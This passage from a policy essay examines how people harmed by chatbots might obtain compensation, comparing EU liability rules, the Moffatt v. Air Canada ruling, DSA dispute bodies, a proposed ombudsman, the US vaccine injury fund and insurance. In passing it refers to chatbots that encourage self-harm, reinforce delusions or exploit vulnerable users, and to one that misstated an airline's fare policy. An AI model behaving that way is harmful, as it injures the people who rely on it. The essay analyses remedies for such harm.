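The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI systems, lets anyone who suspects a breach complain to a national authority. The authority considers complaints when deciding what to investigate, but it does not compensate the people who make them. Germany passed its own law on supervising AI systems in July 2026, the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026).

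The Act also contains few rules that an ordinary chatbot could break. Since February 2025 it has banned systems that manipulate people, or exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or poverty, in ways likely to cause significant harm. Since August 2026 operators have had to make sure people know they are talking to an AI system. The ban might cover a companion chatbot designed to exploit lonely teenagers, but probably not one that merely flatters adults.

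A separate right to an explanation applies when an organisation relies on certain high-risk systems for a decision that seriously affects someone, such as refusing a loan. Lena's chatbot made no such decision about her. Amendments in 2026 postponed the main rules for high-risk systems in areas such as hiring and credit from August 2026 to December 2027, and for AI in regulated products such as medical devices to August 2028. The right to an explanation will have little practical effect until those rules apply.

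A complaint could still help a later lawsuit. If an authority found that a chatbot had broken a safety rule in the Act, the claimant could use the finding to argue that the court should presume a defect.

### Business objections and consumer groups' replies

Manufacturers object to the cost. In January 2026 the Bundesrat (2026), the chamber that represents Germany's states, pointed to the financial burden on manufacturers, especially makers of components. A submission published by the Deutscher Bundestag, Germany's parliament, reminded the government of its promise to examine whether Europe's liability rules for AI need changing. During the negotiations, industry groups also warned that disclosure would bring American-style litigation to Europe and that the presumptions came close to reversing the burden of proof.

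The German government's bill assumes that parties will request disclosure in about 1,000 cases a year and that each request will take a company 40 minutes, at a total cost of €26,000. That estimate is far too low for a case like Lena's, in which staff might need weeks to find and explain seven months of safety records. Disclosure can be expensive, as the companies say, but judges can narrow a request, and only the companies have the records.

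BEUC, which represents consumer organisations across Europe, argued in 2022 that AI systems are too opaque for ordinary people to prove that a company was at fault. The directive does not require them to prove fault, but they still have to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused their harm. The same opacity makes this difficult, which is a good reason for requiring companies to disclose evidence.

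The presumption of causation is harder to defend, because a court might hold a company responsible for an illness that would have developed anyway, and the company may find it very hard to prove that its chatbot was not the cause. But without the presumption, people whom a chatbot did injure would lose because scientists cannot yet explain their illness. An operator can insure itself or spread the cost over all its users, which a patient cannot do. That favours the presumption, provided that courts demand real evidence that the link is likely.

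### The six questions under Europe's rules

1. Who learns of the harm? The operator and the court, once the injured person sues. Countries must publish final judgments from their appeal courts.
2. Who outside examines it? A judge, usually with the help of an expert in a case like Lena's.
3. Who can order a change? The directive provides only for compensation. Authorities can act under the AI Act if a chatbot breaks its rules.
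4. Where can the user complain? In a national court for compensation, or to an AI Act authority about a breach. Consumer associations can also sue on behalf of groups.
5. Who pays? The operator, the developer of a defective model or, for a foreign company, its importer or representative in the EU. If they are insolvent, a country may compensate victims through a fund but does not have to.
6. Who can obtain the evidence? A claimant with a plausible case, through a court order. If the company does not comply, the court presumes a defect.

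## Compensation without a lawsuit: the Air Canada ruling and the US vaccine injury fund

Even under Europe's new rules, Lena Vogt has to sue and risk paying the company's legal costs. Hardly anyone would do that over a few hundred euros. People with small losses can sometimes go to a cheap tribunal or a complaints body instead. For serious injuries, some writers on AI law want to copy a US fund that compensates people harmed by vaccines without requiring proof that anyone was at fault.

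### A chatbot's mistake about an air fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver and asked the site's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot answered that people who had already travelled could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. This was wrong, and the answer linked to a page explaining that the airline did not give the discount after a trip.

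Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for the discount within a week. After months of emails, an airline representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline would not refund the difference. Moffatt then took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online tribunal for claims of up to C$5,000. The tribunal issued a nine-page decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), and law professors as far away as Ireland discussed it within days.

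Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. The airline also pointed out that the correct rule was one click away, but Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. He found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information to someone who reasonably relies on it and suffers a loss as a result.

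Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages. With interest and the C$125 tribunal fee, Air Canada had to pay C$812.02. (The two ticket prices in the decision add up to C$10 more than the total Rivers used, so Moffatt seems to have lost C$10 to a slip in arithmetic.)

The claim was worth bringing because Moffatt didn't need a lawyer, who at C$300 an hour would have used up the damages in little more than two hours. An employee represented the airline, and Rivers decided the case from documents, without a hearing. Air Canada relied on its contract terms but did not supply them, so Rivers rejected that defence. The airline also gave no evidence of what the reduced fare would have been, so he accepted Moffatt's figure.

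The Canadian lawyer Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes the ruling as an incremental step from earlier law on automated tools. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, an email to other law scholars, calls it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis, though he expected many similar cases. Courts don't have to follow the ruling, but Rivers was surely right on the main point, and California has since barred companies by statute from arguing that an AI system caused harm autonomously.

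The ruling would help a ChatGPT user less than it helped Moffatt. An airline is the best authority on its own fares, so a customer can reasonably believe what its chatbot says about them. Someone who followed ChatGPT's tax advice would have to explain why they trusted a general-purpose assistant despite the warning that it can make mistakes. Moffatt also had a screenshot of the false statement and an easily calculated loss, and few of the people in the earlier chapters have both.

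### Europe's dispute bodies and the results that platforms ignore

The European Union has a similar system for social media. Under the Digital Services Act, users can ask an independent body, certified by a national regulator, to review a platform's decision to remove a post, suspend an account or leave up something they reported. The platform pays for the review, which is generally free for users. Eder, Russo and colleagues count nine of these bodies in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*. Eder and Russo work for one of them, User Rights in Berlin, so they have a stake in the system's success, but the figures they report reflect poorly on it.

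In the year to March 2026, Appeals Centre Europe received more than 24,000 disputes and made about 10,300 decisions, taking 65 days on average. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), staff could examine the disputed content in about 2,900 of those cases and disagreed with the platform in 59% of them. People who appeal probably have better cases than most, so this doesn't mean that platforms get 59% of all their decisions wrong.

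In the other 7,400 or so cases, the platform did not hand over the content, and the centre ruled for the user by default. Including these default rulings, users won 88% of the decisions. But the rulings are not binding. Platforms only have to engage in good faith, and a default ruling contains no reasoning for them to consider. Campaign groups that reported hate speech won more than two-thirds of over 1,000 reviewed cases, but the centre knows of only a handful in which the platform then acted.

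Compliance depends heavily on the company. The final outcome matched User Rights' view in almost 90% of cases at TikTok, compared with about 13% at Meta. At most 7% of the people who complained about Meta's platforms got what they wanted, compared with 69% at TikTok. Both companies were subject to the same law and the same reviewers, so the gap is a strong argument for making such decisions binding.

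Internal appeals are still worth having, partly because no outside body could hear as many cases. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) cites the European Commission's figure that platforms reversed about 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally.

None of this yet helps someone with a complaint about a chatbot's answers. The dispute bodies deal with online platforms' decisions about posts and accounts, and the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine.

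### What a chatbot ombudsman could decide

An ombudsman is an independent official who investigates complaints against companies or public bodies, usually for free. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service is a good model. Banks and insurers fund it, customers must complain to the company first, and the ombudsman's decision binds the company if the customer accepts it.

A chatbot ombudsman could settle disputes that can be decided from a short record and the operator's own rules. It could order an operator to issue a refund, restore an account banned by mistake, correct an adult's age setting, or delete a false statement about a user from the chatbot's memory. Allan Brooks got only stock replies from OpenAI, and an ombudsman could have ordered the company to have someone read his complaint and answer it. The ombudsman could also order an operator to preserve a conversation, which would cost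 almost nothing and might provide the deciding evidence in a later lawsuit.

It could award small sums for clear mistakes, as Rivers did. Like him, it should assume that any records an operator refuses to supply would have supported the user. Its decisions would be binding, so operators could not ignore default rulings as platforms do in Europe.

An ombudsman could not fairly decide whether seven months of conversation caused a psychotic illness. That decision requires medical experts, a chance to question them, and probably the operator's internal tests. One complaint also should not lead to an order to redesign a chatbot that hundreds of millions of people use. The ombudsman would do better to report patterns of complaints to a regulator. Appeals Centre Europe already does something like this by reporting to the European Commission what its cases reveal.

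The number of cases looks manageable. If one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users took a complaint to an ombudsman each year, there would be 90,000 cases, fewer than Britain's financial ombudsman receives. Charging operators a fee for each case would give them a reason to answer complaints properly themselves.

### How the US vaccine fund works

People with serious injuries need far more money than an ombudsman could award. In the 1980s, American families sued the makers of a vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. All but one maker left the market, according to CBS News' *Vaccine court*, and shortages followed. In 1986 Congress created the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program to keep vaccines available and pay the injured.

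A 75-cent tax on each dose of a covered vaccine finances the US vaccine injury fund. An injured person files a claim against the US health secretary, not the manufacturer, and one of eight judges called special masters decides it. The claimant doesn't have to show that anyone was careless or that the vaccine was defective.

Causation is easiest to prove for injuries on an official list, the Vaccine Injury Table. It covers 16 types of vaccine and gives the period in which each injury must appear. If chronic arthritis begins between seven and 42 days after a rubella vaccination, for example, the special master presumes the vaccine caused it unless the government proves another cause. For any other injury, the claimant must show a medical theory of how the vaccine could cause it, a logical sequence of cause and effect, and suitable timing. The Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury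 Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026) explains that claimants must meet the usual civil standard of "more likely than not".

The fund covers medical care and lost earnings. It pays a fixed $250,000 for a death and up to $250,000 for pain and suffering. The Genetic Literacy Project's *Congress created a mechanism to address rare vaccine injuries* (2026) points out that Congress has never adjusted the pain-and-suffering cap for inflation. The cap would now have to be about three times as high to keep its original value. The fund also pays claimants' lawyers by the hour, often even when the claim fails, and the lawyers may not take a share of the award.

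By 1 August 2026 people had filed about 30,100 claims. HRSA, which runs the programme, lists 13,310 successful claims and 13,360 dismissals in *Data & Statistics* (2026). The fund has paid $5.0 billion to injured people and their families, and another $650 million in lawyers' fees and costs. For claims filed since 2006, it has compensated about two people for every million doses distributed. About 60% of awards come from settlements in which the government did not conclude that the vaccine caused the injury.

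The programme is also solvent. The fund held $4.66 billion in September 2025, according to *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* (2026) by KFF, a health policy research group. That year it earned more in interest than it collected in tax.

### Why claimants still wait and fight

Congress told special masters to decide each claim within 240 days, but decisions take two to three years on average. More than 3,400 claims were waiting in September 2025, about two and a half years' work at the current pace. Congress has never raised the limit of eight special masters. CBS News interviewed Ryan Farrell, a power-line worker who filed a claim in 2019 after a tetanus shot. He waited six years for a ruling that the shot had probably caused his autoimmune disease, and he still didn't know how much he would receive.

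After 240 days a claimant may leave the programme and sue the manufacturer. Some lawyers now seem to use the programme only as a step towards suing. The Congressional Research Service's *Vaccine Injury Compensation Program* (2026) describes one lawyer who had filed and then withdrawn about 320 claims, many so that the claimants could join litigation over Merck's Gardasil vaccine.

Claims that fall outside the table can turn into long contests between experts, with government lawyers opposing the claimant. The largest contest was over autism. Annual claims rose from 120 in 1998 to 2,592 in 2003 as parents blamed vaccines for the condition. Three special masters heard dozens of medical experts in a proceeding that lasted almost a decade. The special masters found no link between vaccines and autism, and the judges who heard the appeals agreed.

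Adding an injury to the table can instead help more claims succeed. The government added shoulder injuries from badly placed injections in 2017, and 77% of the claims decided over the past decade succeeded, up from 28% in the decade before. Whoever controls the table therefore has great power over who gets paid. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the current health secretary and a longtime critic of vaccines, told CBS News that he wants to expand it. He must first consult an expert panel and the public. In October 2026 he launched a campaign to document health problems that people report after vaccination (The Jerusalem Post's *US health secretary Kennedy launches new push on vaccine injuries*).

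A no-fault fund is not necessarily generous. A separate federal programme handles injuries from Covid-19 vaccines and other emergency treatments. It has no judges, pays no legal fees and has no injury table for Covid-19 vaccines. By June 2026 it had decided 8,004 claims and found 149 people eligible, according to HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026).

### Where the comparison with chatbots breaks down

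Nobody could write a table of chatbot injuries today with the same confidence as the rubella entry, because researchers don't know how often chatbots reinforce delusions, in whom, or after how much use. A vaccine is given in a known dose on a known date, but a chatbot user may have thousands of conversations over a year, with several versions of a model, so there is no obvious day from which to count the time to an injury.

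A carelessly drafted table of presumed injuries could be very expensive. About 81,000 ChatGPT users would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect. If 5% of them had discussed suicide with it, and a fund presumed the chatbot was to blame in each of those cases, the fund would pay for 4,050 deaths. At $250,000 each, that is just over $1 billion a year for deaths that, by assumption, the chatbot did not cause.

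A vaccine leaves no record of what it did inside the body, but a chatbot can leave a transcript, so a special master could read what it told someone the day before they hurt themselves. A chatbot table could list events in the conversation as well as diagnoses. For example, it might presume causation if a chatbot encouraged self-harm and the user needed hospital treatment for self-harm within a week. Some of those users would have hurt themselves anyway, but the vaccine programme accepts the same kind of error. Renée Gentry, a lawyer who represents claimants there, told CBS News that Congress thought it better to pay someone who had not been injured by a vaccine than to miss someone who had.

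Vaccines also have a stronger claim to special treatment than chatbots, which no government asks people to confide in. Vaccines protect people other than the recipient, and governments recommend them to nearly every child, so it is fair for the public to look after the few who are injured. Senator Ted Kennedy, who sponsored the 1986 law, described injured children as victims of "an appropriate and rational national policy".

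Tran (2025), in *Bridging Liability Gaps in the Age of AI*, avoids this problem by limiting her proposal. She wants a state-backed fund modelled on the vaccine programme, but only for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test new AI systems under official supervision and with some legal exemptions. She argues that the state shares responsibility for the risk because it designs and supervises those trials. That reasoning is sound for a sandbox, but it doesn't extend to a chatbot that a company releases commercially on its own initiative.

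### Would a fund make companies careless?

American vaccine makers get protection from lawsuits in return for the tax. An injured person must go through the programme before suing for more than $1,000, and anyone who accepts an award gives up the right to sue. In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the Supreme Court held that people injured by a vaccine's side effects can't sue over its design. Most of the families suing OpenAI and Character.AI are making claims about design. If Congress copied the whole arrangement for chatbots, it would abolish the families' best claims and remove much of the pressure on companies to make their products safer.

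There is no good reason to copy that part. Congress shielded vaccine makers because they were abandoning the market. Character.AI's bankruptcy had more to do with computing bills than with lawsuits, and the largest operators show no sign of leaving. A chatbot fund could leave each claimant free to accept its offer or to refuse it and sue.

*The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019) describes a similar fund, proposed by a scholar named Pearl, for people injured by self-driving cars. Victims could choose whether to use the fund, and would give up the right to sue only if they accepted its award. Manufacturers that joined would have to share data and take part in programmes to improve their designs. Vaccine makers, by contrast, take no part in the American programme's hearings, and if a fund pays without examining the product, its administrators may never learn what went wrong.

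The way a fund charges companies also affects their incentives. Suppose two operators have 50 million users each. One causes 250 accepted claims a year and the other causes 50, at $250,000 a claim. With a flat levy per user, each pays $37.5 million, so the safer company pays no less than the other. If each paid for the claims it caused, the first would owe $62.5 million and the second $12.5 million. US workers' compensation insurance already adjusts employers' premiums based on their past claims. But operators would then have a reason to contest claims, which would make the fund somewhat slower.

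In *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, a report on AI systems that act for their users, Haykel (2025) discusses three approaches: liability, immunity in return for safeguards such as audits, and no-fault compensation. He recommends looking for ways to combine them. For chatbots, a compensation fund combined with liability looks much safer than one combined with immunity.

### What a levy might cost

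A fund that accepted 300 claims a year and paid $250,000 for each would cost $75 million a year. Spread across 100 million users, that is 75 cents each, which happens to equal the vaccine tax on one dose. The table also shows the cost if claims rise tenfold. Its last column adds legal costs at the vaccine programme's 2025 rate of about 45 cents for every dollar paid to claimants.

| Accepted claims a year | Total awards | Levy per user | Levy per user with legal costs |
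|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | $75 million | $0.75 | $1.08 |
| 3,000 | $750 million | $7.50 | $10.85 |

A tenfold rise is plausible, since vaccine claims rose more than twentyfold in the five years to 2003. Most of the autism claims failed, but a fund with looser rules would have paid them. The average award could also be lower than $250,000. In the vaccine programme it was about $138,000 in 2025, partly because awards for shoulder injuries are relatively small.

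A company that charges $20 a month could afford even the highest figure, but many companion apps could not. With only 10 million active users, Character.AI would have owed $75 million in 2025 at $7.50 per user, more than its revenue. An operator that can't pay for the harm it causes perhaps shouldn't be in business, but a flat levy would also fall on small operators that cause no harm.

### Compulsory insurance

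Legislators could instead require every operator to carry liability insurance, as most countries require of drivers. An injured person could then recover something even if the operator went bankrupt. Insurers would charge dangerous operators more, and might refuse to cover one that had no age checks or had never tested its chatbot in long conversations. *First, Do No Harm* (2023) predicts that liability insurers will push developers to prevent harm.

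But insurance pays only if the operator is liable. The injured person still has to prove a defect or negligence, and causation, against an insurer experienced at defending claims. Many business policies also exclude claims made after the policy ends, so a user who discovers the injury after the company has closed may get nothing. A small backup fund could cover those cases, like the funds that compensate victims of uninsured drivers.

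Insurers may also not want the business. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI-related liabilities from company policies. Since January 2026 insurers have been able to exclude harm from generative AI using standard wording from Verisk, a firm that drafts policy terms for the industry. But in 2025 insurers at Lloyd's of London began covering losses from faulty chatbots through a start-up called Armilla. The policy pays only if the system performs worse than expected, so it suits a company in Air Canada's position better than a family in the Raines' position.

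Insurers' caution is understandable, because a single bad update could harm users of dozens of apps built on the same model in the same week. Car crashes mostly happen one at a time, and insurers have a century of data on them. A law requiring cover that nobody would sell would in effect ban the product. Mandatory reports of serious injuries would give insurers some of the data they need to set a price.

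*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) considers vaccine compensation as a model for AI, along with the nuclear power industry's way of covering rare but very large losses. Each US reactor operator buys a set amount of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, all the operators contribute to the rest. The largest chatbot companies could form a similar pool to pay claims above a fixed limit, which would give each company a reason to want its rivals to be careful.

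An ombudsman with binding powers could start work now, because resolving small complaints doesn't depend on unsettled science. Larger operators could carry insurance for a limited amount. A no-fault fund should begin with a short list of injuries that the conversation can help establish, and expand the list as the evidence improves.

### The six questions, without a lawsuit

1. Who learns of the harm? The tribunal, ombudsman or fund, once the injured person applies. Vaccine claims go to the government and not to the manufacturer.
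2. Who outside examines it? A tribunal member or dispute body for a small complaint, and a special master for a vaccine injury. None of them routinely examines how the company designed its product.
3. Who can order a change? Europe's dispute bodies can only recommend that a platform reverse a decision. The vaccine fund can award money but cannot change a vaccine.
4. Where can the user complain? A customer in British Columbia can use the online tribunal for a small loss. No ombudsman or no-fault fund for chatbot users exists yet.
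5. Who pays? Air Canada paid Moffatt, and platforms pay for Europe's dispute bodies. A tax on each dose pays for vaccine injuries. A chatbot fund could charge operators by their number of users or by their safety record.
6. Who can obtain the evidence? Moffatt had a screenshot. Tribunals can assume the worst if a company withholds records, but a no-fault fund may never ask for them, unless the law makes the operator hand over the conversation and identify the model version.
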